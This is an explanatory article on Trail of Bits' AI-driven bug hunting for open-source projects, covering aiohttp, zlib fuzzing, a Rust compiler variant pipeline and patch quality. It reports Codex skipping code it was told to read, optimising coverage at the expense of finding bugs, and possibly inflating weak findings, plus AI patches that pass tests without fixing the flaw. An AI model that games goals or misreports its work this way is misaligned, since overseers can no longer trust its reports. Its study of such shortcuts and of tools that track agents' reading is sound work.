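aio-libs is writing them down for aiohttp. Its threat model covers 19 parts of the software, from reading requests to publishing releases. For each part it records what aiohttp trusts, what could go wrong and which protections exist. It also marks the protections that are the job of the applications built on aiohttp. This should settle many arguments in advance, since a report about a missing protection is not a valid report against aiohttp if the application is supposed to provide it. The group says that AI agents can use the document to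 check whether a report is valid and in scope before anyone sends it.

Trail of Bits told maintainers that automatically removing duplicate reports eliminates most of the noise. The tool should compare the affected lines of code, because wording can be misleading. For example, aiohttp's June release fixed a line-length check in the parser written in C and another in the parser written in Python. Reports of the two bugs would sound almost identical, but a maintainer who closed one as a duplicate would have left a bug unfixed.

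Severity ratings also need written criteria, whether a model or a person assigns them. ALT Linux's page also scores each aiohttp flaw under an older version of the scoring system, and seven of the eight get 7.5, or "high". One of the seven is the cookie flaw, which scores 1.3 under the newer version. Under the older one, it is rated as causing no loss of confidential data but a severe loss of service, nearly the opposite of what the advisory describes. A maintainer who sorted by that score would treat a misdirected cookie as urgently as a server crash. The aio-libs incident response plan now includes written severity levels, which maintainers can use to check such scores.

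Maintainers can use the project's AGENTS.md file to point agents to all these documents and instruct them to read the threat model before reporting anything, compare suspected bugs with the list of known non-issues, and use the project's own severity levels. Trail of Bits' engineers later put threat models directly into the goals they set for Codex, for example in their work on the Rust compiler.

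AGENTS.md takes little effort to add, but it has two weaknesses. If the threat model wrongly lists something as safe, every agent that follows it may discard the same real vulnerability. aio-libs reduces this risk by updating its threat model after each new advisory. The file also can't filter out reports from people whose agents never read it. Maintainers can still have their own agent check those reports against the same documents, but only after the reports reach their inbox.

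## zlib: a fuzzing campaign built in a day

zlib was a harder target than the Python projects, because six auditors had finished examining it only four months before Patch the Planet launched. It is a library that compresses data without losing any of it. On 2 July, Trail of Bits reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had built a set of fuzzing tools for zlib in a single day, a job it said would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

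### A small library in a great many programs

zlib saves space by looking for repetition. In "the cat and the dog", for example, it could replace the second "the " with an instruction to go back 12 characters and copy four. It then gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. To restore the original, zlib decodes the symbols and carries out the copying instructions.

Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler wrote zlib, which first came out in May 1995, according to TrustInSoft's *Auditing zlib* (2016). It is free, no patents cover it, and it runs on almost any computer. According to the project's home page, Roelofs and Adler's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, Java adopted it in version 1.1, macOS includes it, and it is an integral part of libpng, a library for PNG images. The kernel of Apple's operating systems also contains a copy of zlib's decompression code,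 *libkern/zlib/inflate.c*.

Many of these programs decompress data from strangers, such as images on a web page. zlib is written in C, which does not stop a program from writing outside the memory it has set aside. If zlib mishandles a malicious file, the file's contents may overwrite other data, which can crash the program or sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

Security researchers have therefore gone over zlib many times. Trail of Bits itself audited it for Mozilla in 2016, with the software-analysis company TrustInSoft. *Zlib Automated Security Assessment* (Dinaburg and Cuoq, 2016) reported subtle problems, which Adler fixed. The audit of early 2026 produced five vulnerability findings and five suggestions for making the code sturdier, but 7ASecurity (2026) still called zlib "robust and well-engineered".

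Even so, bugs have stayed in zlib for years. According to Sophos' *zlib data compressor fixes 17 year old security bug*, one memory error was 13 years old when someone reported it in 2018. The project wrote a fix that April but did not release a new version until March 2022, days after Ormandy (2022) described the same bug in *zlib memory corruption on deflate (i.e. compress)*. He had run into it while tracing a crash in another program.

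### How fuzzing works

Unlike a reviewer, who reads the code, a fuzzer runs it on many inputs to trigger bugs. It needs a harness, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to one of the library's entry points, the functions that other programs call. It also needs seeds, which are sample inputs to start from. For zlib, testers usually supply valid compressed files, and the fuzzer makes small changes to them. Purely random bytes would usually fail zlib's first checks, so most of its code would never run.

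Most modern fuzzers also use coverage feedback, meaning they record which parts of the code each input reaches. If changing one bit of a seed makes zlib run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the altered file and changes it further. Over millions of runs, it can reach deep into the code without being given a description of the file format.

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. If zlib writes one byte past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory set aside for data, the program may keep running normally. Sanitizers add checks to the program that expose such errors. AddressSanitizer (ASan) stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) catches operations whose result the C language does not define. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025), by a developer who has fuzzed about 1,000 projects, reports that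 one of ASan's default limits had been hiding bugs, so the settings matter too.

The same zlib source code can also produce different programs, because developers can switch options on or off before compiling it. One option, for example, handles faulty files from an old compression program called PKZIP. The compiled program leaves out the code for any option that is switched off, so a tester has to compile another variant to test that code.

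zlib already had some of this testing through OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. But a fuzzer explores only what its harness lets it reach. The usual OSS-Fuzz harness for zlib passes random inputs to the gz functions, which read and write compressed files. It is less suited to bugs that appear only after a particular series of events. These are difficult even for specialised tools: Marchand (2026), in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*, describes a fuzzer designed to explore a program's internal states, and explains why it failed to find the flaw in the title.

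### What the model built

Trail of Bits told the model which class of bug to look for but not how to find it. The firm doesn't tell readers which class it was, only that such bugs are critically dangerous in compression libraries. The model's choice of tools suggests the class was memory errors.

The obvious way to start was to read the source code. The model rejected this as a poor use of tokens, the units of text that it processes, because reviewers had left so little to find that way. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code anyway and flag whatever looked suspicious, according to Trail of Bits. GPT-5.5-Cyber instead spent the next several hours building a fuzzing campaign:

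- It compiled zlib with ASan and UBSan, so that memory errors would show up.
- It used existing tests of unusual cases as a guide for its seeds. zlib has good material for this. For example, Adler (2011), in *infcover.c*, wrote tests that run all of the decompression code.
- It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. They covered the main decompression functions, the gz functions, a zip tool called MiniZip and several smaller extras that come with zlib.
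- It compiled variants of zlib to expose code that the default version leaves out, including the PKZIP option.

Each step is routine for a specialist, but Trail of Bits was impressed that the model combined them in the right order without instructions. Adding the variants was sensible, since zlib's next release fixed a bug that occurs only with the PKZIP option. The release notes do not list who found it.

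The most productive harness tested backpressure, which random data can't create. Backpressure occurs when, for example, a program compresses a log and sends it to another machine that reads it slowly. The operating system stores the waiting data until its storage is full, then accepts no more. Some programs don't wait for room, so zlib has to keep track of what it has already sent and continue correctly later. The model's harness made the operating system apply backpressure and found bugs in the resulting states.

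A program can reach these states without misusing zlib. Adler's tests show why ordinary coverage is not enough to find such bugs. A test can run every line of a function and still miss an error that occurs only after a failed write. This part of zlib was also too new to have been covered by most of the heavy reviewing of the past two decades. According to NewReleases' *zlib 1.3.2 Release Notes* (2026), support for writing without waiting arrived on 17 February.

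### A crash that was not a vulnerability

Early in the campaign, a harness crashed a function called inflateBack. A program that uses inflateBack gives it two callbacks, which are functions for inflateBack to call. One fetches compressed data and the other receives the result. The crash occurred when a callback was missing.

Whether this crash is a vulnerability depends on who could cause it. Someone who sends a malicious file controls the compressed data, but the program's developer decides which callbacks to supply. A developer who left one out would probably see the crash the first time they ran the program. Trail of Bits said the crash required a state that was extraordinarily unlikely in practice. The model logged it as unreachable and went on to find several more serious problems. The firm said a weaker model would tend to report the crash.

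zlib's November release fixed a different bug in the same function. A copying instruction could point back to before the start of the data, and inflateBack would follow it and copy leftover memory into the output. This needn't cause a crash, but it is much more worrying. The trigger is in the compressed data, which an attacker can write, and leftover memory may contain secrets. Roelofs and Adler credit it to Kornel Lesiński and not to Trail of Bits, perhaps because neither ASan nor UBSan is designed to detect the use of leftover memory.

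Experienced auditors also have trouble rating severity. In *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, James (2026) shared the February audit's findings on a security mailing list, including one rated "high". Josefsson (2026) replied that this flaw seemed to affect only systems that lack a common text-formatting function, and asked whether anyone knew of a real system like that.

Trail of Bits had given the model a strict definition of a reportable finding, and thought this mattered as much as the automation. Without one, it said, an agent confidently reports normal errors on damaged files and crashes caused by using zlib incorrectly. Other teams have had less success using AI to sort findings. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described an AI system for finding flaws in web applications in which roughly 80% of the raw findings were false positives. A second agent, whose only job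 was to disprove findings, reduced this to about 60%. Sorting is probably easier in fuzzing, because a sanitizer's output is direct evidence of a memory error.

### One target, six sessions

The work went less smoothly than the July report suggests. Trail of Bits wrote in a later post that Codex kept returning to the parts of zlib it had examined first and didn't reach the rest. When the engineers added a coverage requirement to the goal to correct this, Codex concentrated on coverage and its search for vulnerabilities became lacklustre.

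This makes sense because an agent can increase coverage by running code without trying to break it. Coverage feedback helps a fuzzer choose which inputs to develop further, but if coverage is the goal, an agent could meet it with something like Adler's test file and find no bugs.

The engineers then had Codex survey the whole codebase and choose the five most promising areas. They started a separate session to look for bugs in each, plus a sixth to search freely through the remaining code. Each agent now had only one task, and coverage came from how the engineers had divided the work. The sixth session also gave some protection in case Codex had chosen the areas poorly.

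Trail of Bits said this worked "drastically better" but gave no figures, and six sessions may have used more computing time than one. A test by Eddie Zhang, which PentesterLab described, gives some independent support. He tried several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours and missed it. A smaller model found it every time when a simple program gave it the code one file at a time. In both cases, assigning the model parts of the code worked better than relying on it to cover everything.

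### The fixes in November

Trail of Bits withheld its findings in July because zlib's maintainers had not yet fixed them. Version 1.4 came out on 4 November, about four months after the report. Its release notes attribute these problems to the firm, six of them with the firm's own reference numbers:

| Number | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 003 | After a stalled or failed write, zlib could write past the end of a buffer | Fixed |
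| 004 | Skipping damaged data too early could leave zlib with a one-byte buffer, which it might later overrun | Fixed |
| 008 | A setting that should close a file when another program starts used the wrong flag | Fixed |
| 009 | On some systems, a request to create a new file could erase an existing one | Fixed |
| 013 | Repeatedly inserting extra bits during compression could overrun a buffer | Fixed |
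| 014 | Inserting extra bits during decompression could make zlib read from before the start of its input | Fixed |
| None | On Windows, an extraction tool could write files anywhere | Fixed |
| None | An optional C++ component trusts a length given in the file and can write past the end of a buffer | Not fixed; the notes recommend a newer component |

The firm's numbering reaches at least 14, so some findings are missing from the notes. They may have been minor or duplicates, or they may be among the fixes that the notes list without a number. The engineers also helped write the fixes. Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, keeps a copy of zlib's change log that lists nine changes by one Trail of Bits engineer in late October. Two only clarify the documentation. One states explicitly that undocumented functions are not part of zlib's public interface, which should help maintainers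 reject reports that depend on misusing them.

Only finding 003 is linked to a CVE in the notes, and outside researchers had found it too. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE, credits Ali Firas and Michael Mullins in its advisory and rates the flaw's severity 8.3 out of 10. Finding 003 is probably one of the backpressure bugs from the July report, since both involve gz functions and stalled writes, but Trail of Bits has not said so.

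The CVE became public on 3 September, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026), two months before zlib 1.4. It first covered only the versions that could write without waiting. The advisory now goes back to version 1.2.11, from January 2017, because other kinds of failed write can lead to the same error. The ability to write without waiting therefore made an old mistake easier to trigger. If Trail of Bits did find this flaw by July, keeping it secret gave the maintainers about two months, which was not enough time to release a fix.

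Debian, a Linux distribution, prepared its own fixed packages, according to its *CVE-2026-85091*. Its *zlib* shows that they reached the development version on 25 October and the stable version on 7 November.

### Was it really one day instead of weeks?

The comparison is Trail of Bits' own estimate. Both of its posts give the time only as "weeks", and nobody timed a researcher doing the same job. The estimate is believable for the setup work, since a person would have to learn a dozen interfaces and write a harness for each. The November fixes are good evidence that the firm's work on zlib found real bugs.

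But the day excludes the patches, the four months until their release, and possibly some of the engineers' own work. The July report describes a model working without human intervention, while the later post describes engineers revising their approach until they settled on six sessions. Trail of Bits does not say whether the day included those attempts. The model also started with a library that had plenty of tests and a definition of valid findings that took expertise to write. A day may not be enough for software that is harder to run in isolation.

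The campaign was not exhaustive either. The zlib 1.4 release notes list nine security fixes to the core library, and Trail of Bits reported five of the flaws. The notes credit Theorem with one of the other four, which could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Trail of Bits promised to publish its harness and findings once a fixed version was out, which would let others check how much the model built and how well it works. A month after the release, Trail of Bits does not appear to have published the harness.

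### Attackers can fuzz too

The success of its zlib campaign worried Trail of Bits. Fuzzing a new target properly used to require someone who could write harnesses, work out which states were valid and recognise crashes that could not happen in practice. This kept casual attackers away from most software. The firm argued that with a capable model, a skilled researcher can audit far more code, and an unskilled attacker can give the model a goal and supervise its work.

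Its answer is that defenders should fuzz their software first, with strict rules about what counts as a finding, and fix the bugs before attackers find them. PentesterLab agreed that easier setup and triage would make fuzzing practical against many more targets, for attackers and defenders alike. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, also says that the cost of finding security bugs is falling sharply. The program in the title was a version of zlib with a mathematical proof of correctness. Fuzzing it exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, the software that the proven code relied on.

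The claim about unskilled attackers is open to doubt, since Trail of Bits later wrote that good results still depend on an expert who knows where to look and can check the model's output. OpenAI also limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders, but that restriction covers only one company's model, and others can find bugs in zlib too. According to the release notes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found one of the flaws fixed in November. The model that succeeded in Zhang's test ran on local hardware, where an AI company can't monitor its use or cut off access.

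Finding a bug first is also only useful if the fix reaches users before an attack does. Fixes to zlib spread especially slowly because so many programs contain their own copy. MetaCPAN, which catalogues Perl modules, warned users of its zlib module that they needed a new version to get the fixes from the February audit. The boot loader U-Boot also has its own copy, and Rini, in *zlib*, ported the fix for the old compression bug to it separately. The maintainers of such copies now have to add the November fixes too.

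## The Rust compiler: searching for relatives of known bugs

A bug in zlib is also in every program that contains a copy of the faulty code. But programmers also repeat mistakes without copying code, because one wrong assumption can lead to the same error in several places. Variant analysis is the search for other bugs with the same cause as a known one. Trail of Bits used it to search the compiler for the programming language Rust. Every Rust bug the firm submitted through Patch the Planet came from a single automated pipeline, which its engineer Kevin Valerio built around Codex's /goal feature.

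### Why old bugs lead to new ones

A known bug is evidence that developers make a certain kind of mistake and that the tests can miss it. The fix often repairs only the place where somebody noticed the problem.

A good example from Rust's own history involves transmute, an operation that takes the bytes of one value and treats them as a value of another type. The compiler first checks that both types have the same size, as they must. The bug report *Transmute special-case doesn't take into consideration alignment or enum repr* gave three examples of conversions that the compiler should have refused, each accepted because of a different point in the code. Two involved alignment, which restricts the memory addresses where a value may start and can make a type larger. For example, a one-byte value with an alignment of eight bytes takes up eight bytes. The third involved enums, types whose value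 is one of a fixed list of options.

Years later, *transmute* (RalfJung, 2026) reported that the check was still ignoring a setting that changes alignment. Its fix went into Rust 1.98. None of this came from Patch the Planet. But someone who had read the first report and asked where else the compiler gets sizes wrong might have found the remaining problem much sooner.

Variant analysis finds only bugs similar to ones that somebody has already reported. To find a new kind of bug, engineers need another technique, such as the fuzzing they used on zlib.

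### Soundness holes and miscompilations

A compiler turns the source code people write into machine code a processor can run. Rust's compiler is also meant to ensure that a program can't write outside the memory it has set aside, unless the programmer has marked part of the code "unsafe". C, the language zlib is written in, allows such writes.

A soundness hole is a bug that lets ordinary, "safe" code break this promise. Noratrieb (2022) reported one that can be shown in a few lines. A function returns a null pointer, a memory address that points to no data, but its declaration hides the exact type of the result. The rest of the program treats the result as a Box, a pointer that Rust guarantees will lead to real data. The compiler should have rejected this mismatch, but it accepted the program, which then tried to read data that was not there, even though the code never used the word "unsafe".

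In a miscompilation, the compiler turns correct source code into machine code that does something else, so a programmer can't find the fault by reading the source code. Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026) describes a simple case that the Rust team fixed in October. When a Rust function passes true or false to a program in another language, it should send 1 or 0. On common PC processors, the compiler could leave seven of the eight bits unspecified, so the other program might receive a different number. Suppose a function checks whether a user is an administrator and returns false, but the caller receives 6. If the caller treats every number except 0 as true, it gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers.

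Such bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026 the Rust team fixed a miscompilation that had been present since at least version 1.87, ten versions earlier, according to the Rust Project's *Announcing Rust 1.97.1* (2026).

The danger these bugs pose is harder to judge. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* is a plan to close every known soundness hole in Rust's type system, the rules about which kinds of value can go where. It describes these holes as obscure and says they have rarely, if ever, affected software in real use. It also predicts that attackers will eventually exploit one if the holes stay open. An attacker normally can't choose the source code that a developer compiles, so a typical soundness hole is less urgent than a flaw in a web server that anyone can reach. A miscompilation can still be serious because it can put the same flaw into many correct programs.

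### From a list of old bugs to a report

Valerio's pipeline first downloads every issue labelled P-critical in Rust's bug tracker. Maintainers use this label for bugs that could delay a new version of the compiler, so the search starts from a list that experts have already sorted. But the label covers much more than security. According to the Rust Project's *Prioritization*, it can also go to a change that stops existing code from compiling, a compiler crash on ordinary code, or a common error message that has become very confusing. The label also misses some security problems, because maintainers may give a soundness hole a lower priority if it is hard to trigger.

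Rust has a separate label for soundness holes, I-unsound, which would have been a more direct place to start. Trail of Bits does not explain why it chose P-critical instead. One advantage of P-critical is that maintainers have already said they care about these bugs.

An orchestrator then starts a separate Codex session for each issue, so that no single agent spends all its time on the first few bugs or the easiest ones. This step doesn't filter out any issues.

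Before a session starts searching, a gate checks whether the original issue is a real vulnerability, and the pipeline skips it if it isn't. This removes issues about confusing error messages and most of those about code that no longer compiles, whose relatives would probably be more of the same. It also saves computing time, since the search is likely to use the most.

For the remaining issues, Trail of Bits asks the agent to find a security problem with the same root cause as the original bug. The agent receives one sentence describing the risk, but not the full diagnosis or the backtrace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure. Trail of Bits kept the instruction short to leave the agent free to explore other parts of the compiler.

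Two AI judges then examine each candidate. One checks whether the bug is a security risk, which should remove ordinary errors. The other examines the proof of concept and checks whether the bug could cause harm that matters under Rust's threat model. This should remove problems that sound alarming but couldn't be used against a Rust program. Both judges must approve a candidate before it counts as validated.

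The second judge is a different model. This matters because two copies of one model may make the same mistakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each judge wrongly accepts one in five false positives. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the false positives get past both (1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25), compared with 20% if they always make the same mistakes. Requiring both judges to agree also makes the pipeline lose more real bugs. If each judge wrongly rejects one real bug in ten, again independently, the pair rejects 19% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The trade seems right for this programme, since a false report can take up hours of maintainers' time.

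A person makes the last check, and the pipeline drafts a report only if the bug is confirmed in Rust's official code and is not already in the issue backlog. Duplicates are a risk because the agents search near known bugs. Rust also has known soundness holes that stay open for years because the obvious fixes would stop valid programs from compiling. An agent could easily rediscover one of these, prove that it is real and convince both judges, but the report would still be useless.

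OpenAI's launch announcement includes a diagram of nearly the same sequence, with old CVEs in place of Rust issues, so the design is not specific to compilers. Neither company says how many candidates each stage removed, so it is impossible to tell whether the gate, the judges or the human check did most of the filtering.

### What the Rust search found

The bugs included a soundness hole and a miscompilation, both fixed in Rust 1.98. The stable version was released on 20 August, according to the Rust Project's *Rust 1.98.0* (2026). Trail of Bits gave no issue numbers for the bugs, and the release notes don't credit individual fixes to their finders, so outsiders can't easily look up how serious they were. But Rust's maintainers accepted both as worth fixing, which is better evidence than an AI judge's verdict.

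Fixing the compiler doesn't repair programs it has already compiled. Developers of programs affected by the miscompilation have to recompile them with the new version and send the results to their users.

Rust 1.98 also introduced a new miscompilation. The compiler sometimes put a null pointer where the address of a function should have been. This might only crash the program, but it could in principle have any effect. The team fixed it two weeks later, according to the Rust Project's *Announcing Rust 1.98.1* (2026). New bugs like this one give a variant search new starting points, so it makes sense to run the pipeline more than once.

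Trail of Bits says Rust's maintainers assumed a whole team was looking for bugs, when it was only Valerio. This is a good indication of how much one specialist can now produce. It also means one specialist can create a team's worth of work for the people who review the reports.

### Turning old CVEs into search rules

The engineers also searched for variants of old CVEs. Trail of Bits said a pipeline for this took a day to build, and that nearly everything it produced was worth an expert's attention. The firm later described using Codex to turn each project's past CVEs into rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. Semgrep accounts for the code's structure, so a rule can match every call to a certain function even if the variable names differ.

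Before the engineers relied on a rule, they checked that it fired on the software version with the old vulnerability and not on the fixed version. Suppose a program once copied data into a buffer without checking the length, and the fix added the check. The table shows how three possible rules would do on this test.

| Rule looks for | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
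| Any copy into a buffer | Fires | Fires | Discarded, because it also matches safe code |
| A copy into a buffer with no length check | Fires | Silent | Kept |
| A copy from a file with no length check, when the data came from the network | Silent | Silent | Discarded, because it misses the known bug |

This test is strong for how little effort it takes. The correct answers come from the project's own history, so nobody has to trust a model's opinion of its own rule. But a rule that matches the exact name of the function the maintainers repaired will pass by separating the two versions, yet never find a second bug.

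The rules that passed produced 11 hits across several projects, which Trail of Bits calls "variant hits". It does not say how many were vulnerabilities or how many rules produced them. The rules may be useful for longer than the hits. Because a rule gives the same result every time and runs without an AI model, a project could add it to its automatic checks to catch the same mistake if it recurs. An agent is better at recognising a mistake that looks different in another part of the code, which is presumably why the Rust pipeline uses agents for the search itself.

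Other /goal searches did not depend on old bugs. In what Trail of Bits called a discovery run, Codex found two potential high-severity flaws in Keycloak, an open-source program that handles logins for other applications. Both were in its support for SAML, a standard that lets one system confirm a user's identity to another. The firm classed them as privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights they should not have. This is serious in login software because other applications rely on it to identify users. The Rust bugs that maintainers fixed are firmer evidence that the method works, since the Keycloak flaws were only described as potential.

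### Three lessons about writing goals

Trail of Bits drew three lessons from the first few weeks. It says its engineers reached them independently, which gives the lessons some support. But they are practitioners' observations, and the firm reports no controlled tests that repeat the same search with and without each technique.

The first is to let Codex write the goal. An engineer gives it the project's threat model and a rough idea of what to look for, and Codex turns them into a detailed prompt. In the firm's example, an engineer wrote two sentences asking Codex for a goal to find one critical flaw in kubernetes-client, a library for programs that communicate with Kubernetes. The flaw had to let a remote attacker run commands under normal settings.

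Codex's version was much stricter. It specified what the attacker could control, such as network replies, and ruled out findings that required administrator access, stolen credentials or control of the user's own settings. The agent also had to check known findings and open issues for duplicates, produce a minimal, safe proof, and stop after one valid flaw. An engineer could have written all this, but Trail of Bits found that Codex did it faster and usually more tightly. The firm does not say whether the search found anything.

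The second lesson is to define the outcome and let the agent decide how to reach it. If engineers want Codex to use fuzzing, they should say only "use fuzzing". Specifying whether to extend an existing harness or build a new one is worse, because the existing one might be fine or a new one might work better.

The firm's own example doesn't follow this rule strictly. Codex's goal for kubernetes-client included instructions to begin with a threat model, followed by a list of the kinds of code to examine first. A useful goal can evidently include some guidance on how to reach it, so the advice is probably best read as a warning against choosing the agent's tools for it.

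Engineers also have to decide how broadly to describe the bug. In one case they gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, and it found nothing. When they shortened the description to one sentence about the class of bug, Codex found many. Trail of Bits reported nine, and maintainers had fixed three of those by the time the firm described the experiment. The firm does not name the project, but the Rust pipeline uses the same kind of one-sentence description.

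The transmute bugs suggest why this might happen. An agent given the exact cause of one of the alignment errors may look only for other places where the compiler ignores alignment. A broader description, such as "the compiler may treat two types as the same size when they are not", also covers the error with enums. An exact diagnosis can also lead the agent back to the code the maintainers have just fixed.

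The difference between no bugs and nine reported ones is large enough to take seriously. But it concerns only one known bug, and an agent can get different results from the same prompt. Vaguer prompts also aren't always better. One of the worst the firm saw was "find bugs in" followed by the project's name. Codex couldn't tell when it had finished, so it kept running and reporting bugs with no practical effect.

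These observations are consistent if the engineer describes the old bug briefly and the standard for a new one at length. With a brief description, the agent has room to explore, and it can use the strict standard to recognise a result that counts.

Codex sometimes reported "no bugs found". The Trail of Bits engineers treated this as an intermediate result and wrote into the goal that the agent should keep searching. This is reasonable for large, old codebases, which almost certainly contain more bugs, but an agent told to keep searching may present a weak finding as a vulnerability. This makes the judges and the human check more important.

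The third lesson is to give each agent one outcome to achieve. When a goal included both finding bugs and reaching high coverage, Codex did one far better than the other, so the engineers divided zlib among separate sessions. The Rust pipeline likewise gives each known bug its own session, and the kubernetes-client goal was to find exactly one flaw.

### How agents cut corners

An agent can often satisfy a goal in a way its author did not intend. Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when the engineers explicitly asked it to read everything. It is hard to tell from the final answer alone whether an agent searched thoroughly and found nothing or never opened the relevant file.

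Before the search starts, Trail of Bits now asks Codex to list the shortcuts a later session might use to meet the goal, then rewrite the criteria in its draft to exclude them. When the engineers discover another shortcut during a search, they rule it out in the next version. This process can only exclude shortcuts that Codex or an engineer has thought of.

The firm also built aicov, a tool that tracks which lines of code Codex has read, so that the engineers have a record to compare with the agent's account. *agentcov*, a public tool with the same purpose, shows how such tracking can work. If an agent runs a command that displays lines 1 to 200 of a file, agentcov marks those lines as read. It also lists files that the agent never opened and separately counts lines that appeared only in search results. If it can't determine what a command displayed, it records the command as unknown.

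Asymmetric Research, another security company, built a similar tool and tried it on an AI audit of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers. Its tool also shows which part of the task the agent was working on when it read each line. Since another company needed the same kind of record, the problem probably doesn't come just from how Trail of Bits writes its prompts.

An agent can display a whole file without analysing it, so even a perfect record of reading has limits. If engineers made "read every line" part of the goal, they might get a complete record from a poor search, as with coverage in zlib. The record is more useful for finding neglected code, which the engineers can then give to another session.

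A threat model deals with a different shortcut, in which the agent exaggerates the importance of a real bug. Trail of Bits referred to a file called THREAT_MODEL.md in almost every goal and considers it the most effective resource for this kind of search. The file defines a valid bug without prescribing how to find it, so it fits the advice about outcomes and paths. For a compiler, it might explain that a crash on a strange program is usually harmless because the developer just gets an error, while a miscompilation could endanger everyone who uses the finished program. This gives the agent a reason not to report the crash as critical.

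The firm recommends that every open-source project write such a file. One maintainer quoted on Trail of Bits' programme page said the findings were all correct and "realistically assessed for threat level". That is encouraging, but engineers had also checked the findings by hand, so their quality can't be credited to the threat model alone.

### What the engineers still had to do

Codex did the searching and much of the sorting, but Valerio chose where to start and designed the later stages. Trail of Bits says that an expert running such a search also has to understand what the project's maintainers expect from a report, and that a person can write a good prompt only if they know exactly what they are looking for.

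When Codex writes the goal, as advised, it can supply the wording and many of the details, but somebody still has to provide a sound threat model and notice when the draft has missed the point. A maintainer who copied Valerio's design would also need someone to judge the results who can tell a real soundness hole from an odd-looking program that the compiler is right to accept.

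## From finding to fixing: patch quality and the backlog

By about the end of October 2026, Patch the Planet had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and maintainers had merged fixes for 472 of them. These figures come from the tracker on Trail of Bits' programme page, which already linked to a post of 21 October. The backlog is large, although the tracker probably overstates it. Most of the fixes seem to have held up, but a fair number needed correcting before or after maintainers merged them.

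### What the tracker counts

| Stage | Issues | Share of all reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch written and still open | 207 | 10% |
| Patch written and merged | 472 | 23% |

The 23% is a reasonable guide to how much of the work is finished, but it probably understates the share of real bugs that have a fix. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a more detailed version of the tracker, calls the entries "potential bugs" and includes reports closed during triage. The table most likely counts those reports under "awaiting a patch". If 300 of the 1,376 were duplicates or false positives, for example, the merged share of real issues would be 27%. Trail of Bits does not publish the actual number.

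Several reports can also concern the same bug. Scapy, a Python tool for creating and inspecting network traffic, has well over 100 entries. Four of them describe traffic from the database PostgreSQL stopping a Scapy capture, and they look like the same problem. Three are rated medium severity and one is rated high, so the ratings aren't entirely consistent.

Maintainers have merged fixes for about 70% of the issues that have a patch (472 of 679). This is not an acceptance rate for patches, because the 679 include only issues with an open or merged patch, and patches that maintainers closed without merging seem to be left out. The 70% is also a share of issues, and one patch can fix several. According to Trail of Bits (2026), maintainers had merged just over 130 pull requests by its own engineers when it reviewed them in October. The other fixes presumably came from patches that covered several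 issues, from private work and from maintainers who wrote their own.

The detailed tracker gives slightly earlier totals of 2,036 reports, 466 merged fixes and 213 open ones. Between the two counts, the programme added 19 reports and maintainers merged six fixes, but the number of issues with a patch stayed at 679. The interval is too short to show a trend. Some of the reports are old, since reporting peaked on 2 June with 224. One maintainer quoted on the programme page praised the findings and said it would "take us a while to get through them all".

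### How a patch can fail

A merged patch is not necessarily a good one. Suppose an online shop uses two functions to work out a charge, one for adding an item to an order and one for changing the quantity:

```python
def add_item(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity

def change_item(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity
```

Neither function checks the quantity, so a customer who orders −1 books receives the price of a book as credit. The person who reports the bug demonstrates it by adding −1 books. Here is what four possible patches would do:

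| Patch | Add −1 (the demonstration) | Add −5 | Change to −1 | Change to 0, to remove an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject −1 when adding | Blocked | Still possible | Still possible | Works |
| Reject all negative numbers when adding | Blocked | Blocked | Still possible | Works |
| Reject everything below 1 in both functions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No longer works |
| Reject all negative numbers in both functions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Works |

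Only the fourth patch is correct. The first blocks just the demonstrated case, the second leaves the same bug in the other function, and the third breaks something customers rely on. All four pass a test that repeats the demonstration, so to tell them apart, a reviewer has to know that the second function exists and that 0 is a valid quantity there.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how often AI patches fail like this. The Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The crashes were real, but they came from synthetic vulnerabilities used in the final of AIxCC, a US government competition in automated bug finding and repair. Each agent received the code, the crash log and the input that caused the crash, and had three attempts to write a patch that compiled, passed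 the project's tests and stopped the crash.

The researchers then checked the results by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. With the weakest, about 40% were wrong.

The team found 145 such patches and sorted them by type, counting some more than once. The most common fault, in 55 cases, was changing the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch suppressed the crash without repairing its cause, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the real error was a miscalculated length. In 28 cases the patch put a check in the right place but made it too weak. Many agents also fixed a variant of the Log4j flaw incorrectly, by restricting a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols instead of switching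 it off.

These rates don't apply directly to Patch the Planet, which has had newer models and engineers to direct them, whereas Team Atlanta ran the agents on default settings with no human help. But the result shows that a project's existing tests are a poor final check on a security patch, since all of the 145 patches passed them.

### How the programme's patches have fared

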